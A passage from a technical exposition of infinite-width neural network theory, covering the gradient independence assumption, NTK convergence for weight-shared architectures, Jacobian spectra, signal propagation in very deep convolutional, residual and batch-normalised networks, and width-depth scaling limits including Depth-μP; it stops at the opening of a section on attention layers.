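To see why, let $W$ be the last hidden matrix, with $u=Wa$, and let $v$ be the output weights. The gradient at $u$ is $g=\sigma_w\,v\odot\varphi'(u)$. Because $g$ depends on $Wa$, the rule for transposes adds a multiple of $a$ to the Gaussian part of $W^\top g$. That multiple is proportional to the average derivative of $g$ with respect to $u$, which is

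$$\sigma_w\,\mathbb{E}[v]\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi''(U)] .$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[v]=0$, the correction vanishes and leaves exactly the Gaussian that the independence assumption predicts.

A symmetry argument extends this to the earlier layers. Reversing the sign of $v$ reverses every gradient in the network but does not change the forward pass. Since $v$ and $-v$ have the same distribution, each average derivative equals its own negative, so it is zero. Yang's early version of the theorem, from 2019, assumed this symmetry by requiring every backward vector to be an odd function of the output weights.

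Under the assumption, the backward matrices are independent of the forward ones, but repeated uses of the same backward matrix are not independent of each other. In a recurrent network, backpropagation multiplies by the same $W^\top$ at every step, so the calculation must account for this reuse.

The result also supports work by Amari, Karakida and colleagues on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to its parameters. They had used the independence assumption to study the matrix's eigenvalues. Up to a constant factor, the nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the NTK on the same inputs, so Yang's proof covers their calculations too.

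### When the output is an average

Yang's counterexample is a network with two hidden layers whose output is the plain average of the last one. The nonlinearity in the second layer is the square, so

$$u=Wa,\qquad y=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2 .$$

The input is zero and the first layer adds 1 to every neuron, so $a$ is a vector of ones. The entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$. Backpropagation gives

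$$n\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}=2W^\top u=2W^\top Wa .$$

Under the independence assumption, each coordinate of this gradient is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, so its mean square is 4. But $W^\top Wa$ tends to $a$ plus standard Gaussian noise, so the true mean is 2 and the variance is still 4. The true mean square is therefore 8, twice the value under the independence assumption.

A simpler way to check the mean is to scale the whole layer. The output is quadratic in $a$, so making every activation 1% larger makes $y$ about 2% larger. Since $y$ is close to 1 and every $a_i$ is 1, the coordinates of $n\,\partial y/\partial a$ must average about 2. A mean of zero would imply that scaling the layer had no first-order effect on the output.

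The check fails because every output weight is $1/n$, so there are no random signs to cancel the correction. The size of the error depends on the average of $\varphi''$, which is 2 for the square and about 0.40 for ReLU when the pre-activations have variance 1. For tanh, $\varphi''$ is odd and averages to zero, so the independence assumption gives the right answer in this network even though the check fails. The failure comes from averaging over neurons, so a convolutional network that averages over pixels and then applies random output weights still passes.

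Averaging also makes the limit depend on the order in which the widths grow. Suppose the first hidden layer has $n_1$ neurons and the second has $n_2$, and let $r=n_2/n_1$. The entries of $W$ now have variance $1/n_1$, and each coordinate of $W^\top Wa$ contains a sum of $n_2$ squared entries of $W$. This sum tends to $r$. The coordinates of $2W^\top Wa$ have mean $2r$ and variance $4r$, so their mean square is $4r(1+r)$, while the independence assumption gives $4r$.

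If the first layer grows to infinity before the second, $r$ tends to zero and the assumption becomes exact. It is wrong by a factor of 2 if the two widths stay equal as they grow, and by a factor of 3 if the second layer stays twice as wide as the first. Jacot and colleagues sent the widths to infinity one at a time, starting from the first layer, so they did not need the assumption. Yang's joint limit recovers their formula for fully connected networks with random output weights. When the two limits disagree, the joint one is closer to real networks.

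### One formula for networks that share weights

Weight sharing makes it impossible to grow the widths one at a time. A recurrent network, for example, uses the same matrix at every step, so its width cannot differ between steps. Yang and Littwin (2021) point out in *Tensor Programs IIb* that the sequential limit Jacot and colleagues took does not make sense for such a network.

The split into forward and backward factors still works. Suppose a network uses $W$ several times, each time computing some $y=Wz$. The gradient for $W$ is then a sum over these uses, and the contribution of $W$ to the NTK is a double sum:

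$$\sigma_w^2\sum_{(y,z)}\;\sum_{(y',z')}\frac{g_y\cdot g_{y'}}{n}\;\frac{z\cdot z'}{n},$$

where the first sum runs over the uses of $W$ on input $x$ and the second over its uses on $x'$. In a fully connected network there is one use per input and so one term. A recurrent network that takes $T$ steps has $T^2$ terms.

In a simple recurrent network with a single output after the last step, only $T$ of these $T^2$ terms remain. The gradients at step $t$ of one sequence and step $s$ of the other are uncorrelated in the limit unless both steps are equally far from the end. If they are not, one gradient has been multiplied by $W^\top$ more times than the other, and tracing both back towards the output eventually pairs the output weights with a vector uncorrelated with them.

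For two sequences of equal length, the remaining terms pair each step with the same step in the other sequence. A network with a separate matrix at each step would have the same terms, so sharing the weights does not change the kernel. For sequences of different lengths, such as Yang's sentences of 7 and 9 words, the remaining terms pair different steps, and separate recurrent matrices would contribute none of them.

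In other architectures the double sum runs over different things, and researchers worked out the main cases separately:

| Architecture | Where the network reuses a matrix | Pairs in the sum | Derived for this architecture by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | At every pixel | Pixels | Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, 2019 |
| Graph | At every node | Nodes | Simon Du and colleagues, 2019 |
| Recurrent | At every time step | Steps | Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, 2020 |
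| Attention | At every position in a sequence | Positions | Jiri Hron and colleagues, 2020 |

According to Yang and Littwin, these derivations were informal and did not prove that the kernel of an actual network converges. Yang's theorem establishes convergence for all of these types at once. The NTK converges with probability 1 on any finite set of inputs if the network passes the Simple GIA Check, its forward and backward passes can be written as a tensor program, and the derivatives of its nonlinear functions grow no faster than a polynomial. Attention and layer normalisation also need the extended tensor program language, which can compute averages over neurons.

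Yang published a first version of this theorem in February 2019, with the convolutional kernel as a worked example. All four papers in the table came later, so the general theorem did not stop papers on single architectures from appearing. Someone still has to turn the double sum into an algorithm for each architecture, and Yang wrote separate ones for a recurrent network, a transformer and a batch-normalised ReLU network.

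Yang tested those three algorithms against untrained random networks with widths from 64 to 8,192, using 100 random seeds, and plotted how far the measured kernels deviated from the calculated limits. Yang reports that theory and simulation agree. The test is most informative for batch normalisation, which Yang had left out of the 2019 theorem because the derivative of its plain form grows without bound when a neuron's values across the batch nearly coincide. The small constant that practitioners usually add to the denominator keeps the derivative bounded.

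### From initialisation to training

The kernel at initialisation predicts the course of training only if it stays the same. A network with one hidden layer shows how the output can change while the kernel does not. Let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\varphi(h_i),\qquad h_i=\omega_i x ,$$

where $x$ is a single number and only the $\omega_i$ change. Take one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a training input $x_t$, and let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output there. The pre-activation of neuron $i$ at another input $x$ changes by

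$$\Delta h_i=-\frac{\eta\,e\,x\,x_t}{\sqrt n}\,v_i\,\varphi'(\omega_i x_t).$$

This is of order $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.01 at width 10,000. To first order, the output changes by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\,e\,x\,x_t\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2\,\varphi'(\omega_i x)\,\varphi'(\omega_i x_t)\;\longrightarrow\;-\eta\,e\,\Theta(x,x_t),$$

which does not shrink with width. Each neuron's change carries a factor $v_i$, and the output multiplies it by $v_i$ again, so the random signs cancel and the small changes add up. After any fixed number of steps the pre-activations are still the same in the limit, so the next step uses the same kernel.

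The problem of the transpose returns with a second hidden layer. Ignoring activation derivatives, a gradient step on the first layer's weights changes that layer's activations by a multiple of $W^\top g$, and the next forward pass multiplies this change by $W$. The effect on the output therefore depends on the inner product of $g$ with $WW^\top g$. If $W$ and $W^\top$ were independent, this inner product would be negligible and training the first layer would not change the output. $WW^\top g$ actually contains a copy of $g$, which produces the first layer's contribution to the NTK. The gradient independence assumption is therefore safe for the first backward pass but fails after one training step.

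Yang and Littwin deal with this by writing all of training as one tensor program containing every forward pass, backward pass and weight update. They use the general theorem with the correction for transposes, because the master theorem in *Tensor Programs II* covers only programs that resemble a first backward pass. They also need the language with averages, because each weight update depends on the network's output, which is a single number.

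They then express each change in the output as a sum over pairs of paths through the network. A pair contributes in the limit only if both paths pass through the same matrices in the same order, which for a simple recurrent network means that the paths have equal length. Adding up the surviving pairs gives the NTK at initialisation. For stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time,

$$f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)\;\longrightarrow\;-\eta\,\Theta(x,x_t)\,\mathcal L_t'\big(f_t(x_t)\big),$$

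where $\mathcal L_t$ is the loss on the example at step $t$. The kernel is not random in the limit, but the initial function $f_0$ is. Two infinitely wide networks trained on the same examples in the same order therefore differ only because they started from different functions.

Earlier proofs for fully connected networks bounded how far the kernel could move during training, and each new architecture needed new bounds. Yang and Littwin's theorem applies to any architecture representable in the extended language, but it gives no rate of convergence. It also holds the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, so it does not establish how wide a network must be for the kernel to describe its training until the training error is near zero. Their method can handle momentum and weight decay, though the kernel then generally changes from step to step. The fixed kernel also depends on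 the NTK parametrization, and other parametrizations let the hidden layers change during training.

### The singular values behind the gradients

The NTK depends on the average squared size of the gradients. Two networks can have the same average but very different behaviour, because one may pass all gradient directions back equally while the other magnifies a few and erases the rest. The singular values of the Jacobian from input to output distinguish these cases. If $\Phi^\ell$ is the diagonal matrix of slopes $\varphi'(u_i^\ell)$, the Jacobian is

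$$J=\Phi^{L}W^{L}\,\Phi^{L-1}W^{L-1}\cdots\Phi^{1}W^{1}.$$

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, calculated the distribution of its singular values for Gaussian weights and for random orthogonal weights, in the limit of infinite width. An orthogonal matrix, up to an overall scale, rotates or reflects vectors without stretching any direction more than another. The mean squared singular value is $\chi^L$ for both kinds of weights, so it is 1 at the edge of chaos. The variance of the squared singular values there is

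$$L\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(U)^4]}{\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(U)^2]^2}-1+s\right),$$

with $s=0$ for orthogonal weights and $s=1$ for Gaussian ones. Each layer thus adds the relative variance of its squared slopes and the relative variance of the squared singular values of its weight matrix.

| Nonlinear function | Variance, orthogonal weights | Variance, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear network) | 0 | $L$ |
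| ReLU | $L$ | $2L$ |
| Hard tanh, 99% of neurons with slope 1 | $0.01L$ | $1.01L$ |

Hard tanh is the identity between $-1$ and 1 and constant outside that range. With 100 layers and orthogonal weights, the variance is about 1 for the hard tanh network and 100 for a ReLU network. Since the mean is 1, a variance of 100 means that a small share of very large values accounts for most of the total. Orthogonal weights help little with ReLU because its slope is 0 for half the neurons, whatever the scale of the pre-activations. With hard tanh, shrinking the pre-activations as the network gets deeper can hold the variance constant, because fewer neurons reach the flat parts.

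With Gaussian weights, the variance grows at least in proportion to depth for any nonlinear function. Pennington and colleagues show that only orthogonal weights can give a stable distribution at great depth, and that they can do so with a shifted or smoothed ReLU but not with the ordinary ReLU. Simulations at width 1,000 matched their predictions. In 2017 the same researchers found that tanh networks with orthogonal weights and well-conditioned Jacobians learned orders of magnitude faster.

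Their calculation assumes that the weight matrices and the slope matrices are asymptotically free. For ordinary random numbers, independence lets us find the distribution of a product from the distributions of its factors. The eigenvalues of a matrix product also depend on how the factors' eigenvectors line up. Take two matrices that each keep half of all directions and delete the rest. If they keep the same half, the average eigenvalue of their product is 1/2, and if they keep opposite halves it is 0. If the two sets of directions are unrelated, it is 1/4. Large matrices are free when their eigenvectors are unrelated in this sense, so that the eigenvalues of each factor determine those of the product. Formally, if $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$, freeness requires

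$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(A-\bar a I)(B-\bar b I)\big]\to0,$$

and the same for longer alternating products and for polynomials in the matrices.

The slopes in $\Phi$ depend on $Wa$, but knowing $Wa$ fixes what $W$ does in only one of $n$ directions. A trace averages over all $n$ directions, so one of them makes no difference in the limit. Yang makes this rigorous by computing traces with a tensor program, as in the proof of the semicircle law.

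Freeness also gives another explanation of the Simple GIA Check. When the output weights are random and independent of the rest of the network, the backpropagated gradient points in a typical direction, so its squared length depends only on the average squared singular value. In the network with squared activations and an averaged output, backpropagation multiplies $W^\top$ by the vector $2Wa$, which lies exactly in the exceptional direction. That direction has almost no effect on the trace, but it determines the squared length of this gradient, which is twice what the average would suggest.

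Yang's theorem assumes Gaussian weights, so it justifies the calculation by Pennington and colleagues for Gaussian weights but not for orthogonal ones, which give the most useful initialisations for training very deep networks.

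## Very deep convolutional, residual and batch-normalised networks

Yang's 2019 theorem applies only when the number of computation steps stays fixed as the width grows. At any given depth, a wide enough network follows its infinite-width limit, but the width required may increase with depth. Signal propagation analysis nevertheless takes the width to infinity first and then runs the resulting recursion to great depth. The theorem does not establish how the recursion behaves after hundreds of layers or whether a network of ordinary width still follows it at that depth, so both need separate study.

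### A convolutional network with 10,000 layers

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the positions of an image, and each of its $n$ channels holds one number per position. In one dimension, with a filter that reaches $k$ positions to either side, the pre-activation of channel $i$ at position $\alpha$ is

$$u_i^{\ell}(\alpha)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}W_{ij}^{\ell}(\beta)\,\varphi\big(u_j^{\ell-1}(\alpha+\beta)\big)+b_i^{\ell}.$$

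The weights at offset $\beta$ have variance $\sigma_w^2v_\beta/n$, where the shares $v_\beta$ add up to 1. Ordinary initialisations make the shares equal.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, followed the covariance between two positions of the same image. With many channels it obeys

$$K^{\ell}_{\alpha,\alpha'}=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\sum_{\beta}v_\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(U_{\alpha+\beta})\,\varphi(U_{\alpha'+\beta})\big],$$

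where the $U$ are Gaussian with covariance $K^{\ell-1}$. This is the fully connected recursion, applied to pairs of positions instead of pairs of inputs and then averaged over the filter. The averaging does not move the fixed point, so the edge of chaos is exactly where it was for fully connected networks.

The averaging does change how the covariance approaches the fixed point. We can split any deviation from it into waves that run across the image. At the edge of chaos, each layer multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by

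$$\lambda(\omega)=\sum_\beta v_\beta\cos(\omega\beta),$$

which is $(1+2\cos\omega)/3$ for a filter with three equal shares. A deviation that is the same everywhere in the image has $\omega=0$ and passes through unweakened. On a ring of eight positions, the longest other wave has $\lambda\approx0.80$, so it shrinks by a factor $e$ every 4.6 layers, and after 50 layers only about 0.002% of it remains. A fully connected network has one depth scale for the correlation between inputs, whereas a convolutional network has one for each wave.

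Xiao and colleagues suspected that losing these waves would hurt accuracy on new images. They trained networks of 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10 with equal shares. The networks could fit the training set, but test accuracy fell with depth until the deepest network was only slightly better than a fully connected one.

The formula for $\lambda$ suggests a remedy: give all the variance to the central weight, so that $\lambda=1$ for every wave. Xiao and colleagues combined this with orthogonal weights and called it Delta-Orthogonal initialisation. In a $3\times3$ filter, eight of the nine weight matrices start at zero and the central one is a scaled random orthogonal matrix. These layers therefore process each position separately at initialisation, and training has to build the connections between neighbours.

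Orthogonal weights solve a separate problem. A convolution is multiplication by a large matrix, so the analysis of Jacobians by Pennington and colleagues applies here too. Xiao and colleagues trained a 4,000-layer network on MNIST with Gaussian weights and with orthogonal weights. The Gaussian version was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the orthogonal version reached 95% after 10,000.

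With Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, tanh networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers all trained, and the number of epochs they needed did not depend on depth. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. With equal shares, orthogonal weights gave about 70% on CIFAR-10 at 2,048 layers, while accuracy with Gaussian weights had fallen below 70% at 259 layers.

These networks had 128 channels, so the deepest had about 78 times as many layers as channels. A theorem that fixes depth and lets width grow does not guarantee that the prediction holds in that range. It held anyway, which is strong evidence for the analysis, though it does not show that such depth is useful. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that accuracy stops improving after tens or hundreds of layers.

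### Where the limit loses weight sharing

Treating a convolutional network as a Gaussian process over images also requires the covariances between different images. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) proved convergence to a Gaussian process when the number of channels grows in all layers together. *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) derived an equivalent kernel at the same time.

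Write $K_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x')$ for the covariance between position $\alpha$ of image $x$ and position $\alpha'$ of image $x'$, and $A_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x')$ for the same quantity after the last nonlinearity. The NNGP kernel depends on how the network turns its $d$ positions into an output. One option is to give every position its own output weights, known as flattening. Another is to average each channel over all positions first, known as global average pooling:

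$$K^{\text{flat}}=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_{\alpha}A_{\alpha,\alpha}(x,x'),\qquad K^{\text{pool}}=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}A_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x').$$

The flattened kernel uses only covariances between the same position in both images. The recursion computes these using only same-position covariances from the layer below, because the filter shifts both positions by the same amount.

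Novak and colleagues compared this with a locally connected network, which has the same layout but a separate filter at each position. Separate filters make different positions uncorrelated but leave the same-position covariances unchanged. The two architectures therefore have identical flattened kernels, so without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on the Bayesian predictions of the infinitely wide network.

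For example, suppose the input is a row of ten pixels that wraps around at the ends, and the network has one convolutional layer with a filter of width 3, tanh and no biases. Image $x$ has a single bright pixel at position 2, and $x'$ has one at position 6. No filter position covers the bright pixel in both images, so the flattened kernel between them is zero and their outputs are independent under the Gaussian process. The pooled kernel also compares different positions, such as position 2 of $x$ with position 6 of $x'$, where the filter's inputs are identical. It gives the two images the same covariance as $x$ has with itself.

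Computing the kernel requires much more computation with pooling. A $32\times32$ image has 1,024 positions, so each pair of images needs about a million covariances instead of about a thousand. Novak and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the kernel from many random finite networks. On CIFAR-10 the Gaussian process with pooling had a test error of about 23%, against about 15% for the best trained network with pooling.

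Weight sharing appears to matter in ordinary trained networks, even without pooling. Some convolutional networks approached the performance of their Gaussian process as they gained channels, while well-tuned ones, especially ReLU networks with a large learning rate, clearly beat it. Fully connected and locally connected networks showed no such gain, so Novak and colleagues conjecture that weight sharing is responsible, though they had not separated its effect from those of finite width and gradient descent. Without pooling, the convolutional kernel is correct and computable, but it does not capture weight sharing, the architecture's distinguishing property.

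### Slower growth with skip connections

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed fully connected residual networks without batch normalisation. The simpler of their two models is

$$x^{\ell}=x^{\ell-1}+\varphi\big(W^{\ell}x^{\ell-1}+b^{\ell}\big),$$

and the full model multiplies $\varphi(\cdot)$ by another random matrix, with entries of variance $\sigma_v^2/n$, and adds another bias.

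For tanh in the simpler model, the mean square of $x^\ell$ grows by nearly 1 per layer, because most pre-activations end up far from zero, where $\tanh^2$ is close to 1. Each step back through a layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by

$$1+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(u^{\ell})^2\big].$$

The pre-activations have variance of about $\sigma_w^2\ell$, and tanh has an appreciable slope only near zero. The share of neurons in that region falls like $1/\sqrt\ell$, so the factor is about $1+C/\sqrt\ell$. Multiplying over $L$ layers gives roughly

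$$\exp\Big(\tfrac43\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\sigma_w\sqrt L\Big).$$

This growth is slower than exponential, but with $\sigma_w=1$ and 100 layers the leading term is already about 42,000. Quadrupling the depth only doubles the exponent, whereas it quadruples the exponent in a plain network away from the edge of chaos.

| Network | Mean square of activations | Approach of correlation to its limit | Growth of squared gradient |
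|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, tanh | Proportional to $\ell$ | Power of $\ell$ | $e^{C\sqrt\ell}$ |
| Residual, ReLU (full model) | Exponential | $\ell^{-2}$ | Exponential |
| Residual, ReLU to a power $a$ with $3/4<a<1$ (full model) | $\ell^{1/(1-a)}$ | Power of $\ell$ | Power of $\ell$ |

Skip connections therefore do not guarantee slow growth. In the full ReLU model, each layer multiplies the mean square of the activations by $1+\sigma_v^2\sigma_w^2/2$, and with the variances Yang and Schoenholz used, their simulations overflowed after about 100 layers. The mean square of the gradients with respect to the activations grows by the same factor per layer during backpropagation. A weight's gradient is the product of an activation and a backpropagated gradient, which grow at the same rate in opposite directions through the network, so the weight gradients have about the same size in every layer.

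In experiments on MNIST, the best initialisation for tanh networks limited the growth of gradients. The largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy followed $\sigma_w^2L\approx170$ in the simpler model, so quadrupling the depth cut this variance to a quarter. For ReLU, by contrast, the best networks had the largest activations and gradients possible without overflow, because these networks kept different inputs furthest apart. Yang and Schoenholz concluded that standard initialisations cannot be optimal for residual networks, because these initialisations ignore depth.

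### Batch normalisation makes gradients explode

Batch normalisation gives every neuron a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch, but it does not keep gradients steady in wide fully connected networks without skip connections. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradients in these networks grow exponentially as they propagate backwards through the layers, whatever the weight variance or nonlinear function.

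For a large batch, we can calculate the rate in a few lines. Once the covariances between examples have settled to a common value, a neuron's normalised values across the batch behave like independent standard Gaussians $Z$. The next layer's pre-activations then have variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\varphi(Z)]$ across the batch, and the next normalisation divides by its square root. On the way back, the gradient passes through that division, the weight matrix and the slope $\varphi'(Z)$. Its mean square therefore changes by the factor

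$$\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(Z)^2]}{\sigma_w^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\varphi(Z)]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(Z)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[\varphi(Z)]}.$$

The weight variance cancels, so tuning it does not change the factor. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the numerator is at least as large as the denominator, with equality only if $\varphi$ is affine. Every other activation function therefore gives a factor above 1. For ReLU, the squared gradient norm grows by a factor of $\pi/(\pi-1)\approx1.47$ per layer, so over 50 layers the gradient norm grows by a factor of about 14,000. Without batch normalisation, the same ReLU network initialised with weight variance $2/n$ has a factor of exactly 1.

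Small batches add some growth, because dividing by a measured standard deviation is nonlinear. For a network with no other nonlinearity and a batch of $B$ examples, the growth factor is $(B-2)/(B-3)$, or about 1.03 for $B = 32$.

Yang, Pennington and colleagues confirmed in experiments that deep batch-normalised networks without skip connections do not train under common initialisations. Keeping the activation function close to its linear range reduced gradient growth and made deeper networks trainable. They also found that gradient sizes differed far less between layers after a single optimisation step, so the growth rate at initialisation poorly predicts the rate during the rest of training. Their result does not rule out preventing gradient explosion through other changes to the architecture or the weights, and *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) studies how to use batch normalisation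 without it.

### When depth and width grow together

So far the width has gone to infinity before the depth. To see what this order hides, take a plain ReLU network with weight variance $2/n$ and no biases, and follow the squared length of its activation vector. Each layer multiplies it by

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(g_i,0)^2,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. This factor has mean 1 and variance $5/n$, and the factors of different layers are independent. After $L$ layers the squared length still has its original mean, but its mean square has grown by

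$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L}\approx e^{5L/n}.$$

At width 1,000, this is 1.05 for 10 layers and about 148 for 1,000 layers. The logarithm of the squared length is a sum of many small independent terms, so the squared length tends to a log-normal variable as depth and width grow with $L/n$ fixed. When there are as many layers as neurons per layer, the median is only about 8% of the mean, because a few networks with very long vectors keep the mean at its original value. If the width goes to infinity before the depth does, this randomness disappears.

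Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica showed that the NTK of such networks has the same problem: when depth and width are comparable, it is random at initialisation and changes during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, calculated how random it is. They used the ratio $\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\Theta]^2$ for a single input, which is 1 if the kernel is fixed. At the edge of chaos, for inputs with far fewer coordinates than the layers have neurons, their formula gives:

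| Layers divided by width | Ratio | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 1 | 56 | 740% |

A network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons each is therefore already far from having a fixed kernel. Simulations at widths from 100 to 500 agreed with the theory.

In the ordered phase, the ratio tends to 1, and the first gradient step leaves the kernel almost unchanged. However, gradients vanish in this phase, so most of the kernel comes from the biases of the last few layers. A very deep fully connected network has a stable kernel only when its earlier layers contribute little to that kernel.

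Mufan Li, Mihai Nica and Daniel Roy extended the analysis to several inputs. When depth and width grow in proportion, the covariance matrix of the inputs follows a random path through the layers. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026) studied that path for linear networks with many inputs in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*. In this case, the spread of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues depends on $mL/n$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. For 200 orthogonal inputs, width 10,000 and only 5 layers, the fixed-input limit predicts that all eigenvalues stay at 1, but their formula spreads them between about 0.50 and 1.80. A network can therefore be much wider than it is deep and still be far from the limit on a data set of ordinary size.

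Some physicists treat infinite width as a first approximation and calculate corrections to it. Roberts and Yaida (2021) do this in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which is based on research with Hanin. They track the departures from a Gaussian distribution, which are absent in the first layer, appear in the second and accumulate with depth. They consider these corrections essential because, in their analysis, infinitely wide networks do not learn representations of the data. They also look for the best ratio of depth to width, a question that arises only at finite width.

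### Residual networks in which the order does not matter

Skip connections can remove this sensitivity to the ratio. Consider

$$x^{\ell}=x^{\ell-1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\,W^{\ell}\varphi(x^{\ell-1}),$$

with ReLU and weight variance $1/n$. Each layer multiplies the mean square by $1+1/(2L)$, so over the whole network it grows by about $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$ however many layers there are. The random part of each layer's change in squared length has relative variance of about $2/(nL)$. Adding up $L$ layers gives $2/n$, which shrinks with width whatever the depth, whereas the plain network gave $5L/n$.

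Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved that the width and depth limits commute at initialisation for this scaling. The covariance between two inputs tends to the same value whether the width goes to infinity first, the depth does, or both do together at any relative rate. Hayou (2023), in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the error by a constant times $1/\sqrt n+1/L$. The limiting covariance follows a differential equation in $t=\ell/L$. For two nearly perpendicular inputs, it gives a final correlation of about 0.14, while in a plain ReLU network the correlation tends to 1 as depth grows.

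Hayou also allowed a different multiplier $\alpha_{\ell,L}$ for each layer. Activations stay bounded exactly when $\sum_\ell\alpha_{\ell,L}^2$ does, and under mild further conditions the limits commute. The limits also commute when every multiplier is $1/L$, but this scaling is not useful because the hidden layers contribute nothing to the limiting covariance.

If the multiplier is instead applied to the skip connection, as a constant factor below 1 at each layer, early contributions fade exponentially and the network behaves more like a plain one. If such a network also uses a version of ReLU that approaches a linear function as depth grows, its covariance is random when depth and width grow in proportion but fixed when width grows first. The results of Hayou and Yang therefore justify the usual order of limits for suitably scaled residual networks, but not for deep networks in general.

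### Bringing depth into the general theory

In defence of the general approach, one could argue that these findings are corollaries of one recursion. At any fixed depth, the rules for limit variables produce the recursions for Gaussian convolutional, residual and batch-normalised networks without a new central limit argument for each. The methods for studying these recursions also overlap. Xiao and colleagues found the convolutional phase boundary by linearising around a fixed point, as others had done for fully connected networks.

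But a recursion does not by itself show how a network behaves at great depth. Adding a skip connection takes one extra line in a tensor program. In a tanh network, that line reduces gradient growth from exponential in the depth $L$ to $e^{C\sqrt L}$, while in a ReLU network it makes activations grow exponentially. The rules of the language don't show either result, or that tanh residual networks need smaller weights at greater depth. Using the recursion for very deep networks also assumes that it stays accurate there. In plain ReLU networks of width $n$, it does so only while $L/n$ is small, and Hayou and Yang had to prove separately that it stays accurate in residual networks.

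*Tensor Programs VI* is the most direct attempt to extend the general approach to depth. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) use the master theorem to take the width to infinity, with training included, and only then let the number of residual blocks $L$ grow. They multiply each block's output by $L^{-\alpha}$, make the weight updates proportional to $L^{-\gamma}$, and ask which exponents give a useful limit:

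| Exponents | Behaviour as $L$ grows |
|---|---|
| $\alpha<1/2$ | Activations blow up at initialisation |
| $\alpha+\gamma<1$ | Training blows up |
| $\alpha+\gamma>1$ | Training changes nothing |
| $\alpha+\gamma=1$, $1/2<\alpha\le1$ | Neighbouring layers compute nearly the same thing |
| $\alpha+\gamma=1$, $\alpha>1$ | Activations blow up during training |
| $\alpha=\gamma=1/2$ | Features change, and layers stay different |

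They call the last choice Depth-μP and combine it with μP for the width. With 100 blocks, each block contributes about 0.1 to the activations at initialisation. These contributions are independent, so their sum is about $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$. A training update changes each contribution by only about 0.01, but the changes are strongly correlated, so they also add up to about 1. The learning rate stays constant with depth for plain stochastic gradient descent, but must fall as $1/\sqrt L$ for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient.

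Taking the limit in $L$ required new analysis specific to residual networks, because the master theorem did not supply it. For linear networks, Yang and colleagues write every limit variable as a combination of basic Gaussian variables, but the number of coefficients grows with the depth. They treat the coefficients as functions of a layer's relative position between 0 and 1 and derive integral equations for these functions. They prove convergence for depths that are powers of 2, assuming that the equations have a well-behaved solution.

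Their order of limits also needs separate justification, since the result about commuting limits at initialisation does not cover training. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, provide one for linear networks with Depth-μP and a fixed number of gradient steps. If training clips large gradients, the mean squared difference between the output and its limit vanishes as width and depth grow in any order. Without clipping this fails, and they prove only that large errors become rare, though these errors may still dominate the average.

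Yang and colleagues trained networks with thousands of blocks and found that good settings for shallow networks carried over to deeper ones. But Depth-μP is optimal only for blocks with a single weight matrix, and modern transformer blocks all contain more than one. Suppose a block has two matrices, $V$ and $W$, with updates $\Delta V$ and $\Delta W$ of relative size $1/\sqrt L$. Terms containing one update contribute about $1/L$ per block and add up to order 1. The term containing both updates contributes $L^{-3/2}$ per block and adds up to only $1/\sqrt L$, so the joint effect of the two updates vanishes in the limit. Yang and colleagues show that no choice of exponents avoids this while keeping the layers different from one another. In their experiments, which included a transformer trained on web text, blocks with more than one matrix performed worse than single-matrix blocks, and their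 best settings shifted with network depth.

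## Attention layers

A convolution mixes positions with the same weights for every input. An attention layer computes its mixing weights from the input itself, which makes its infinite-width limit harder to find. Suppose a sequence has $s$ positions, each with a vector $x^i$ of $n$ activations. The layer multiplies each vector by three random matrices to produce a query $q^i=W_Qx^i$, a key $k^i=W_Kx^i$ and a value $v^i=W_Vx^i$. The score

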